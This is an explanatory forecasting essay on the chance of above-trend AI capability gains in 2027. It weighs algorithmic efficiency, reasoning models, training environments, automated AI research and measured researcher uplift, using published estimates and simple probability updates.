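Ho and colleagues' range, which reaches 50-fold, describes uncertainty about the average yearly growth in efficiency over past years. Those years produced the same scores whatever the average was, so if efficiency has been growing 20-fold a year, another year of 20-fold growth would be ordinary. The range is therefore not evidence that efficiency could easily grow 40-fold next year instead of sixfold and produce a 22.5-point gain.

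The efficiency gain that a fast year needs rises with the estimate of the usual gain. The table assumes that training compute grows fivefold as usual and that a normal year brings 15 points:

| Llama family behind the estimate | Usual yearly efficiency gain | Gain needed for 22.5 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA | 5-fold | About 29-fold |
| LLaMA 2 | 4-fold | About 19-fold |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 20-fold | About 280-fold |

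Forecasters who prefer different rows all expect a gain of 15 points in a normal year, and their forecasts differ only if an input changes. If training compute stopped growing, the LLaMA 2 figures would imply a gain of about 7 points and the LLaMA 3.1 figures about 10. Judging the chance of a fast year requires knowing how much efficiency growth varies from year to year, which none of these estimates measures. The yearly gains on the index already include that variation, so the wide range of estimates is no reason to change the starting probability of around 15%.

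Efficiency gains may depend on the amount of compute used, however. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compares modern language models with LSTMs, the design that preceded today's Transformers. According to Epoch AI's account of the experiments, Transformers were 6.3 times as efficient as LSTMs in training runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, the total gain of modern models over LSTMs exceeds 20,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to Transformers accounts for 72% of that gain, and a better balance between model size and training data accounts for most of the rest.

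If this is right, much of the measured yearly progress comes from using two old ideas at ever larger scale. Slower compute growth would then also slow efficiency gains, and a year without compute growth would bring even less than the 8.6 points calculated earlier. But the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude, and the experiments leave out post-training. Epoch AI thinks better training data also explains a large share of progress, partly because capabilities kept rising in a year when training compute grew little.

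### What reasoning models added

A new method is the most likely source of a sudden gain in efficiency, and reasoning models are the best recent example. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, they were as big an improvement as the Transformer, at least on some benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, would have needed roughly ten times as much pretraining compute to match the reasoning model o1 on three benchmarks of science and mathematics.

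By the accounting equation, a tenfold gain adds about 9 ECI points. Adding that to a normal year's 15 gives an expected total of 24, and with a standard deviation of 4, the chance of reaching 22.5 would be about two in three. The actual gain in 2024 was only 16.5 points, because the rest of that year's progress was slower than today's. The total of 24 is also too high for a future year, because the rate of 15 points a year already includes the gains from reasoning models, and part of any new method's contribution would only replace those gains as they fade.

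How much of the gain fades depends on where it came from. Reinforcement learning made the models better at reasoning and also taught them to use much more thinking time effectively. Toby Ord (2025), in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, separated the two effects by comparing models at the same length of reasoning. On the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark, training alone added 6 percentage points. Letting the model reason up to 30 times as long added another 28 points, or 82% of the total gain, but made each use 30 times as expensive. On two other benchmarks, Ord found that longer reasoning supplied 63% and 92% of the gain.

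Anson Ho and Arden Berg, who made Epoch AI's tenfold estimate, credit training with about half of the benefit. The split is partly arbitrary, because a model without the training couldn't have used the extra time so well. The training and the extra time both count towards the ECI, but developers can repeat one more easily than the other.

### One-time and repeatable gains

Longer thinking gave such a large boost because developers started from almost none. A January 2026 article by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that covers AI risk, explains that companies could go from no thinking time to a minute per question, but that the world doesn't have enough chips for 10 or 100 minutes in normal use. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* also describes roughly logarithmic returns, so each further improvement of the same size takes several times as much compute as the last.

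Falling prices make some of this gain repeatable. If the price of a given result falls 5- to 10-fold a year, then after about one and a half to two years, 30 times as much thinking time will cost what the original amount did. Prices sometimes fall much faster. In late 2024, OpenAI spent about $4,500 per question to pass ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract puzzles, and a year later it got the same result for $11. Falling prices can therefore support a steady trend, but they're less likely to cause another jump like the one in 2024.

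The cost of running AI models can rise because they are doing larger tasks. To distinguish this from progress that comes from extra run-time compute, Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes comparing the model's cost with a human's. Suppose one model spends $1 on a task that would cost $50 in human labour, and its successor spends $10 on a task that would cost $500. The cost per task has risen tenfold, but both models cost 2% as much as a person. The successor handles a bigger task at the same relative cost, and that gain isn't hard to repeat. If the successor instead spent $250, half the human cost, much of its gain could come from extra run-time compute.

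Reinforcement learning itself also had a cheap start. Suppose a company spends 100 units of compute on pretraining and 1 unit on reinforcement learning, the ratio that was typical before reasoning models, and that each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning improves the scores by the same amount:

| Reinforcement learning | Total with pretraining | Increase in the total for this step |
| --- | --- | --- |
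| 1 | 101 | – |
| 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% |

The first step needs almost no extra compute, while the last needs 5.5 times as much compute in total for the same improvement. Companies have already taken the steps that need little extra compute.

The assumption of equal gains has some experimental support. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on human chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Within the range they tested, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning added a roughly fixed amount to the success rate. Models with more pretraining started with a higher success rate and gained more from each tenfold increase. A one-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. If this also holds for frontier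 models, each new pretrained model partly restores the returns to reinforcement learning, and the gains can recur as long as companies keep improving both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

Shen and colleagues also measured how often a model found the solution at least once in 16 attempts. Reinforcement learning barely changed this rate for the larger models, even as their success on a single attempt rose. The training therefore mostly made the models more reliable on puzzles they could already sometimes solve, although on hard puzzles it also led them to make correct moves that they had almost never made before. 80,000 Hours reports that researchers think reinforcement learning has let frontier models complete tasks that were previously beyond them, since older models almost never completed software tasks longer than about ten minutes, however long they thought, while newer ones often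 complete tasks that take people hours.

Ord (2025) concluded in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that reinforcement learning scales poorly and that people should expect less progress from larger training runs. Growth in the scores didn't slow in 2026, when the frontier gained 19 points by November. This is evidence against expecting progress to fade quickly after the steps that took little compute, though it doesn't refute his account of where the earlier gains came from.

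### The dispute over training environments

In 2025 some people in the field expected reinforcement learning to produce a second jump in capabilities. The method needs environments, which are practice tasks in software with an automatic way to check the result. A coding environment might contain a faulty program and tests that the repaired version has to pass. Those expecting the jump argued that companies had scaled up the compute for reinforcement learning but had trained on poor environments, because they couldn't get enough good ones quickly. They predicted that capabilities would leap ahead of the trend once companies had enough good environments.

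Ryan Greenblatt disagreed in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). He expected environments to improve greatly and to matter a lot, but he thought such improvements were already part of the trend. Companies had been buying better environments throughout late 2024 and 2025, which probably drove a substantial part of the progress in those years. A steady trend is the sum of many advances that each feel like a breakthrough to the people who make them. On this view, even a normal year requires promising ideas inside companies, and progress would slow without them.

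Moving money to environments would give an unusual boost only if companies had neglected them even though they were far more valuable than the companies' other spending. Greenblatt saw no public evidence of such a large mistake. He also thought the supply would take time to grow. A company could reasonably spend $1 billion on environments, enough to buy a million at $1,000 each, but if people have to build them, that many can't be made quickly.

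He sets a higher bar for a break in the trend than a 22.5-point forecast needs. He counts perhaps two massive breakthroughs in about 20 years, which are deep learning at scale, starting with the image-recognition system AlexNet, and large-scale pretraining, starting with GPT-1. That is one per decade, though he would also accept one every 7 or every 20 years. He doesn't count reasoning models, even though the frontier's pace nearly doubled around the time they arrived. Including them makes three breakthroughs in 20 years, or 15% a year. Using that as the chance of a doubling during the year, with a standard deviation of 4, gives about a 10% chance of 22.5 points, somewhat below the starting 15%.

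An advance too small to count as a massive breakthrough could still decide a one-year forecast, provided the rest of the year went normally. Greenblatt dismisses the idea that companies will make a leap once they stop botching their largest training runs, because even a fourfold gain in effective compute is worth only about half a year of progress. But an extra half-year of progress is enough for a 22.5-point year. Under the accounting equation, a fourfold gain is worth a little less, at 5.5 points.

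The scores supported Greenblatt at first. From 1 September 2025 to 1 September 2026, the frontier rose from 150 to about 162.5, slightly less than the trend predicts. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic were spending billions on data, including environments, during this period. In a February 2026 update, 80,000 Hours also knew of no new way to scale AI that explained the recent excitement. It thought many small improvements, such as better data, more efficient reinforcement learning and better software around the models, were adding up.

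By contrast, the record rose by more than 11 points in the ten weeks from the start of September, reaching 174 by 9 November. Anthropic's own index had already been rising at an estimated 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025. The quick jump predicted from better environments didn't happen, but environments may have contributed to both of these gains if good ones took about a year to build and use. Larger training runs and AI help with research may also have contributed, and the companies haven't published enough to separate the effects.

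News that companies have bought better environments should hardly change the forecast for 2027, because they would do so in a normal year too. A large gain from a new training method, with the same pretrained model, compute and thinking time, would be more informative, especially if several companies could reproduce it. Even then, a forecaster should be careful. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt gave some weight to above-trend progress from reinforcement learning, and he later judged that he had still been too optimistic.

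### What would lower the estimate

Falling returns to reinforcement learning on a fixed pretrained model would make an above-trend year less likely. Outsiders could look for successive releases built on the same pretrained model that improve less each time despite more training. Suppose that growth in reinforcement learning supplies 3 of the usual 15 points, and that this contribution disappears. The expected gain falls to 12 points and, assuming no trend break, the chance of a 22.5-point year falls from 3% to about 0.4%.

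A plateau may be hard to predict. The success rate probably follows an S-shaped curve as reinforcement learning is scaled up, but Shen and colleagues note that nobody can reliably locate the upper limit until training gets close to it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly finds that over a limited range of compute, an S-shaped curve and a straight line on a logarithmic scale both fit well. Progress could therefore plateau in the next round of training even if past results show a steady trend. A new pretrained model could also raise the limit.

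Another reason to expect less progress would be run-time costs rising faster than scores. Cost is most usefully measured as a share of what a person would charge for the same task. If new records increasingly depend on settings that cost nearly as much as human labour, developers are running out of room to raise scores by spending more per task, and they can regain that room only as fast as prices fall. Higher total spending is not a concern if scores rise while the relative cost stays the same.

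Finally, the gains might be limited to tasks that a computer can easily check. In 2025, models that had learned to reason through mathematics and code didn't suddenly become able to book a flight or organise an event. 80,000 Hours attributes later progress on such tasks to Anthropic training its models on them directly. If every kind of work needs its own training, a new method is less likely to raise all the benchmarks in the ECI at once. But the ECI leans towards programming and mathematics, so evidence that gains are limited to checkable tasks should lower a forecast about ordinary office work more than one about the ECI.

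## Automated research as a source of acceleration

Progress could also rise above its trend because research speeds up. AI systems now write code, run experiments and fix bugs for the people who build their successors, so a better model can help produce the next one sooner. On Anthropic's own R&D Automation Index, its model Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. The effect on 2027 scores depends on how much further improvement each gain in capability produces through faster research.

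### Where the loop loses strength

A better model shortens some research tasks, so researchers get more done. Some of their results become better algorithms, which the company uses to train a new model. Its staff then start working with that model, but each step in this process loses part of the gain.

Tasks that AI can't speed up limit how much it can accelerate research. Suppose a researcher spends half the week coding and the other half planning, talking to colleagues and interpreting results. If AI cut the coding time to zero, the researcher would get through twice as much work, and a better coding model couldn't raise that further. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an example at Anthropic, where human code review became the constraint as Claude produced more code.

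People disagree about how soon AI will be able to do such tasks. In his August 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ryan Greenblatt says that AI can already match a mediocre machine learning researcher, though mediocre researchers don't contribute much. He expects quick improvement because companies can train models directly on small research problems. A researcher trying to reach a target in half the time can tell when they are halfway there, which is rarely true of a mathematical proof. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, doubts that this training teaches a model to come up with an idea like scaling laws, the formulas that predict how models improve with size and data. Learning to do that takes a longer and more expensive series of experiments.

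Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If everyone at a company codes twice as fast but the number of chips stays the same, more experiments wait in the queue. AI assistants use chips too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites this growth as a sign of how valuable the agents have become.

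New ideas also get harder to find. Tadepalli notes that developers can't repeat easy gains such as removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and data. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.3-fold a year, yet the index has risen along a fairly straight line since 2024. At that rate of hiring, a one-off doubling of everyone's productivity would add about as much labour as ten months of new staff. It would probably be worth somewhat more, since a team that works twice as fast has fewer coordination problems than a team twice the size. Unless AI assistance keeps improving, its effect is more like a one-time jump than a lasting change in the trend.

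Finally, an algorithm has no effect on the frontier until a company trains and releases a model that uses it. If training takes three months, a discovery made in November 2027 can't raise the 2027 score.

### Why doubling productivity doesn't double progress

Greenblatt works out the combined effect in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He measures AI assistance by asking how many times as fast all employees would have to work, without AI, for the company to be equally well off. If that number is *L* and compute for experiments is unchanged, his best guess is:

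rate of AI progress = 2/3 × *L*^0.55 + 1/3

The exponent of 0.55 reflects the limits of labour without more experimental compute. The 2/3 is the part of AI progress that he attributes to algorithms. The remaining third comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. Applied to a 15-point baseline, the formula gives:

| Effective speed of staff (*L*) | Research output | Rate of AI progress | ECI points in a year |
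| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.55 | 1.27 | 1.18 | 17.7 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 1.31 | 19.6 |
| 2.8 | 1.76 | 1.51 | 22.6 |
| 4 | 2.14 | 1.76 | 26.4 |
| 5.3 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 30.0 |

Doubling researchers' productivity raises progress by less than a third. For progress to reach 22.5 points in a year, researchers must be 2.8 times as productive, on average, over the whole time they are developing that year's models.

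That is the minimum, because the last column assumes that AI assistance contributed nothing to the 15-point baseline. If AI assistance had already made baseline progress 1.18 times as fast, the rate without it would be 12.7 points a year, and reaching 22.5 points would take a speed of about 4.

Greenblatt isn't sure of the exponent and finds both 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. A fourfold speed-up of staff would raise progress 1.3-fold (an ordinary year) at the lower exponent or 2.1-fold (a doubling) at the higher one. Anthropic appears to assume an even weaker effect. Its staff had reported an uplift of 4, and the company wrote that doubling its progress would take about ten times the uplift it was seeing. A 40-fold uplift would double progress in Greenblatt's formula if the exponent were about 0.25. Greenblatt estimates that a doubling would take an uplift of 5.3, and he understands that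 the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would put the figure at around 8.

### A loop that needs 15% per point

Cunningham and colleagues ask when the loop could drive acceleration by itself. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI capabilities grow faster and faster without any growth in staff or compute. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

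The return to research is the percentage improvement in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort. They set it at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The response of capability to algorithms is 6.5 ECI points for each 2.7-fold (*e*-fold) gain in efficiency, which they estimate from the relationship between models' scores and their training compute. The remaining quantity, *x*, is the extra research effort from one more ECI point:

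1 × *x* × 6.5 > 1, so *x* > 0.15

Each additional ECI point would have to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by that much.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual value by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. Studies at the time didn't clearly show that AI sped up engineers. If the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff later reported were accurate, productivity would have risen by ln(4) / 16, or about 9% per point. Meeting the threshold over the same 16 points would have required a nearly twelvefold uplift. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't currently strong enough to sustain itself, though it is getting stronger.

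The 9% is probably too high, since they consider the fourfold uplift an overestimate and labour is only one input to research. In Greenblatt's formula, a fourfold uplift raises research output 2.14-fold, or 5% per point. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold uplift had come in the last eight points, the rate would be 17% per point, above the threshold.

The threshold depends on uncertain inputs. Epoch AI's best guess is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. At that rate, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below the 9% estimate. If we keep the earlier assumption of tripling but use the 4.0 ECI points per *e*-fold gain from the accounting equation, the threshold rises to 25%. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore looks unproven, but the calculation can't rule it out.

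Feedback that falls short of the threshold can still matter for a one-year forecast. At 9% per point, the three quantities multiply to 0.56. A permanent 1% increase in research effort then improves algorithms by 1%, the better models add another 0.56%, and the next round adds 0.32%. The total approaches 2.3%, more than twice the effect without the loop. Such a loop would speed up progress for as long as companies keep adding staff and chips, and could produce a 22.5-point year without runaway growth. How much of the effect arrives within one year depends on how quickly companies can train and adopt new models.

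Cunningham and colleagues also describe growth spurts, in which AI speeds up one part of development until another part limits progress. For example, if the low-level code that runs a model uses chips at 50% of their maximum efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency. In training, that doubling would add a one-time 2.8 ECI points by the accounting equation. They think AI is likely to help most where it can check its own results with few resources. A growth spurt could raise one year's total above trend and leave the following year back on trend.

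### Two conditions and 49% of simulations

Tadepalli separates two ways AI gets more useful to researchers. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. In his model, progress can accelerate by itself only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people eventually limit the pace of research, and if only capability improves, the company has to spread the same number of chips over more and more tasks.

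Each condition is a ratio that has to exceed 1. All growth rates are logarithmic, so 0.92 a year means 2.5-fold growth:

efficiency returns = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

capability returns = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

The 0.92 is the yearly growth in efficiency and the 0.86 is the growth in research staff. In the second ratio, 1.93 is the yearly growth in METR's time horizon since 2023, and 0.46 is the share of that growth that comes from better algorithms instead of more compute. The 1.31 describes how research work is distributed across long and short tasks, and implies that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needed people. The 0.39 reflects how poorly one research task can substitute for another.

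Both ratios are above 1, but efficiency only barely. Tadepalli therefore ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates:

| Result | Share of simulations |
| --- | --- |
| Both conditions hold, so progress accelerates by itself | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither does | 7% |

Whether a simulation shows acceleration depends mostly on how fast efficiency grows. Acceleration occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

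Tadepalli warns that his ranges only describe how far the published estimates disagree, so the 49% is not the probability of an explosion in AI progress. It is even less suitable as a probability for 2027, because his condition describes the long run, as AI takes over nearly all research tasks, and doesn't give a date. Where the lower ratio is 1.07, as in his central case, each doubling of cumulative research eventually makes progress only 5% faster. On a trend of 15 points a year, that is less than one extra point, so in most years such an "explosion" would be hard to tell from steady progress.

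This also explains how Tadepalli can get a ratio just above 1 when Cunningham and colleagues get 0.56. They ask how much AI has helped researchers over the past 16 ECI points, while he projects the trend to a time when few tasks need people. He also leaves out the need for compute to run experiments, which could prevent an acceleration that his model predicts. His model doesn't include AI that surpasses the best people at choosing research directions either, and such AI could cause an acceleration that the model doesn't predict.

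### How much faster researchers work

Greenblatt's formula needs a good measure of uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up researchers' work, and so does Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 9% per point. Estimates differ more than tenfold:

| Evidence | Result | Likely direction of error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's later study of software developers | 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast | Too low |
| METR's survey of technical workers, early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times as productive | Probably too high |
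| METR's analysis of coding transcripts, January 2026 | 1.5 to 13 times as fast | Too high |
| Poll of Anthropic's research teams, March 2026 | About 4 times the output | Too high |
| Greenblatt's estimate for Anthropic, April 2026 | 1.55 times as fast | Unclear |
| Estimate from Anthropic's code output, July 2026 | About 2.5 times the output | Unclear |

METR's first trial, in early 2025, had the best design. It randomly assigned open-source developers' tasks to be done with or without AI. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR recounts that the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had in fact made them about 20% slower. In the later study, fewer of the developers who expected AI to help a lot took part, because they were less willing to give it up for half their tasks. METR therefore considers the resulting estimates too low. The estimates also cover developers in general, who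 may get less help than researchers with access to a company's best unreleased models.

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used an AI judge to read 5,305 transcripts from seven METR staff and estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The analysis covers only tasks that the staff chose to give to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. These may include tasks they would never have done by hand, such as building a dashboard, so the estimated time savings can overstate the gain in useful work.

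Polls have the same problem. In *My picture of the present in AI* (April 2026), Greenblatt guesses that people asked how much longer their current work would take without AI might correctly answer 3 to 20 times. If asked how much faster they would have to work to give up AI willingly, the same people should say about 1.6 times. Only the second answer belongs in his formula. That figure covers only engineering, and he thought AI progress overall was 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast as it would have been without AI.

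Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports the poll of 130 employees. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview as with no AI model. Greenblatt complained that Anthropic hadn't published the wording of the question or said how seriously it took the answer. He guessed that well-informed employees would put the true figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. If Anthropic's staff overestimated how much AI helped them by the same factor as the developers in METR's first trial, about 1.5, the true uplift would be about 2.7 times. The comparison is loose because those developers had much less experience with AI tools.

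Kwa avoids self-reports by starting from how much code people wrote. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest economic model, total output then rises by the square root of the increase in code:

8^0.5 = 2.8

The result depends little on how well code substitutes for other research work. If it is a good substitute, researchers move most of their time into coding, so they need to code only 4.8 times as fast to produce eight times the code, and their total output rises 2.9-fold. If it is a poor substitute, they spend less time coding, so they must code 23 times as fast to produce the same amount. The time this frees for other work raises their total output about 2.7-fold.

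The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as before. In METR's first trial, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If AI makes Anthropic's code 1.8 times as long for the same functions and helps less with the most important code, Kwa's estimate falls to about 2. People may also write more code because coding has become fun. He settles on 2.5 and says others at METR disagree. Under Greenblatt's formula, 2.5 would mean progress at 1.4 times the usual rate, or nearly 22 ECI points a year.

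### Shares of work

The R&D Automation Index measures how far AI has automated model development at Anthropic. Anthropic divided this work into 378 categories of task, weighted them by the staff time they take, and used its own models to rate how far AI had automated each. It published only the totals. In these ratings, Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work under human supervision.

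The share of work led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, but that doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If the 26% took people no time and AI didn't help with the rest, people would finish all the work 1.35 times as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, that would speed up progress by only 12%. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also assists with much of the other 74%, or smaller, because people still have to supervise the work it leads.

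OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By March 2028, OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher that could choose its own questions and work with much less supervision, according to Fortune (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* adds that the agents did little high-level planning and that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

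OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than ever before, but they had much more compute, so it's hard to tell how much the agents contributed. Naam concludes from OpenAI's task data that the length of work its agents can handle grew far more slowly than METR's trend predicts, which would also be evidence against a sudden acceleration. But agents can still speed up research if they finish tasks of the same length more cheaply or with less supervision.

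### Extrapolating the uplift

The AI Futures Project uses uplift to forecast the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI so good at coding that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. The simplest version of the forecast needs three numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, estimated in summer 2026 that AI made coding twice as fast, that (uplift − 1) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20.

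Subtracting 1 leaves only the part of the speed that comes from AI. It has to grow from 1 to 19:

log₂(19 / 1) = 4.25 doublings

4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, this gives spring 2028. The target matters less than the other two numbers, since raising it from 20 to 32 adds only about four months. The wait is about 44 months with a starting uplift of 1.04, the low end of METR's developer study, and 13 months with Anthropic's fourfold estimate.

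The doubling time comes partly from Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. That is a doubling every two months, or every three and a half after correcting for Mythos being unusually good for its date. Kokotajlo chose five months because other researchers he trusts think growth is slower. If staff overestimate AI's help by a constant factor, the growth rate is more reliable than the level, but growing enthusiasm may have inflated the growth rate too.

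An arrival date in 2028 says little about 2027 until someone converts the rising uplift into progress. Suppose that coding is half of research, as Kwa assumes, so that the speed-up of researchers is the square root of the coding uplift. Greenblatt's formula then gives the rate of progress. If research takes six months to reach a released model, the scores of 2027 reflect work done from July 2026 to June 2027. With a baseline of 15 points, a standard deviation of 4 and no other change in the trend, the results are:

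| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Expected gain in 2027 | Chance of at least 22.5 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 16 | 5% |
| 2 | 19 | 17% |
| 4 | 22 | 48% |

Disagreement over how much AI helps today therefore has a large effect on the forecast. Without AI assistance, the chance would be 3%. The delay before research reaches the public lowers the expected gain in the middle row from 21 points to 19.

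These probabilities are illustrative and probably too high. The calculation assumes that AI assistance contributed nothing to the baseline, that uplift keeps growing exponentially, and that every leading company benefits equally. But Greenblatt thought in April that Anthropic was getting more help from AI than OpenAI was, and much more than Google DeepMind. The calculation also leaves out the effect of ideas getting harder to find during the year. Still, it suggests that steadily rising uplift can produce an unusually fast year before anyone has an Automated Coder.

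### Has progress already doubled?

Anthropic's safety policy requires the company to check whether AI has doubled its rate of progress. The *System Card* for Mythos Preview (April 2026) described the acceleration as "well short of" a sustained doubling attributable to AI. It said AI helped mostly with engineering and less with research judgement. In September the company again found no such doubling.

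A fourfold increase in output at work is compatible with that finding if labour affects progress as weakly as Anthropic assumes. Under Greenblatt's formula, the same increase would speed up progress to 1.76 times the usual rate, which is close to double. The finding therefore depends at least as much on an unpublished conversion from uplift to progress as on the uplift itself.

Mythos improved so quickly on Anthropic's own index that explanations other than automated research were worth considering. *Over eight months of progress in two* pointed to leaked information that Mythos belonged to a new tier of larger models. If so, progress could slow once compute returned to trend. Anthropic might also have focused its training on the kind of benchmark in its index.

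METR's investigation at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, examined why AI progress had sped up. According to Globaia's summary, METR's central estimate was that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, while other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

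If AI supplied 80% of an increase in the rate of progress from 1 to 2, AI alone raised the rate to about 1.8, just short of a doubling. With the same 80% share, AI alone would raise the rate to 2.6 if the total were 3, METR's upper figure, but to only 1.24 if the total were 1.3. METR's estimate therefore doesn't contradict Anthropic's September finding, but it leaves the company little margin for error.

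A progress multiplier of 1.8 is also hard to reconcile with the lower estimates of uplift. Under Greenblatt's formula, it would require Anthropic's staff to be effectively 4.2 times as fast. In April he estimated their uplift at 1.55. Even if the excess over 1 had doubled every five months since then, uplift would have reached only about 2.3 by October, and the models METR assessed came from research done before that. Perhaps AI helped far more than he thought, or labour matters more than his exponent implies. Progress on well-specified tasks may also have outpaced progress in general.

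The evidence is weaker for the frontier as a whole. The public index gained 11 points between September and November 2026, which we might expect if research had accelerated at several companies, but one or two unusually good models could also have produced the gain.

### Results that should change a forecast for 2027

A well-designed survey would give good reason to raise the estimate if it found that researchers at several companies would have to work three times as fast to make up for losing AI. By Greenblatt's formula, a speedup of that size from the start of a year is roughly enough for a 22.5-point gain that year. Comparing staff productivity across successive models would be even more useful, because Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration would hold if each extra ECI point made staff 15% more productive. Companies could test this by randomly giving some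 teams a new model a few weeks before the others.

AI choosing good experiments would also be a stronger sign of acceleration than AI writing more code, since judgement is one of the current limits on the loop. At OpenAI, better judgement might show up as fewer human interventions in day-long tasks and more planning by agents. A higher share of AI-written code would mean little, because Anthropic's share already exceeds 80% and raising it to 95% wouldn't remove the wait for human review or chips.

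Full automation of AI research would outweigh every other factor in the forecast. Greenblatt's median estimate is that the following year would bring four or five years of progress at the current rate, or 60 to 75 ECI points. He expects full automation around 2030 or 2031, so it adds little to the chance of above-trend progress in 2027. But a forecaster who agrees with him about its effects should add nearly a percentage point to that chance for each percentage point of probability they give to full automation by early 2027.

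The estimate should fall if companies keep reporting more code, experiments and automated work while their models' scores stay on trend. That would suggest the extra activity has low value or something else limits progress. The estimate should also fall if uplift stops growing. A steady uplift of 2 or 3 would still help, but part of its effect would fade as ideas get harder to find, and the rest would gradually become part of the baseline. In Tadepalli's model, a self-sustaining acceleration would also be less likely if the cost of running AI at a given level of performance fell more slowly.

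A lack of such reports is only weak evidence against acceleration. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, notes that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release and that existing benchmarks can't measure automated research well. A company whose research sped up sharply in the spring might not publish the numbers until it released the resulting model in the autumn, by which time the model's score could already have resolved the forecast question.

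## Missing signs, pauses and delays

A forecaster may reach the middle of the year without seeing a record-breaking model, a jump in uplift or another usual sign of fast progress. Whether that should lower the estimate depends on how likely the missing sign was to appear by then in an above-trend year. Limits on chips and power, falling returns to a training method and weak measured uplift also lower an estimate, but those are things people have observed. It's easy to give too much weight to the mere fact that something hasn't happened yet.

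### When silence counts

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 15% probability of above-trend progress in 2027 and decides in January to watch for a rise of 10 ECI points by the end of June. Suppose also that such a rise would happen in 60% of above-trend years and 20% of other years. The chance of not seeing it is then 40% in an above-trend year and 80% in any other year, so its absence has a likelihood ratio of 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.5. If June ends without the rise, the odds of an above-trend year fall from 15:85 to 7.5:85, a probability of about 8%.

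If the forecaster checks at the end of March instead, a 10-point rise is unlikely to have happened yet in any kind of year. If the chance is 10% in an above-trend year and 1% in other years, the likelihood ratio of its absence is 0.90 / 0.99 = 0.91, and the probability of an above-trend year falls only to 14%. If the rise had come that early, the ratio would have been 10 and the probability would have jumped to 64%. The absence of an early sign can therefore be almost no evidence even when its appearance would have been strong evidence.

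It helps to choose a sign before checking whether it has appeared. In the spring of 2026, for example, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he would radically shorten his timelines if Mythos had really made Anthropic's staff four times as productive.

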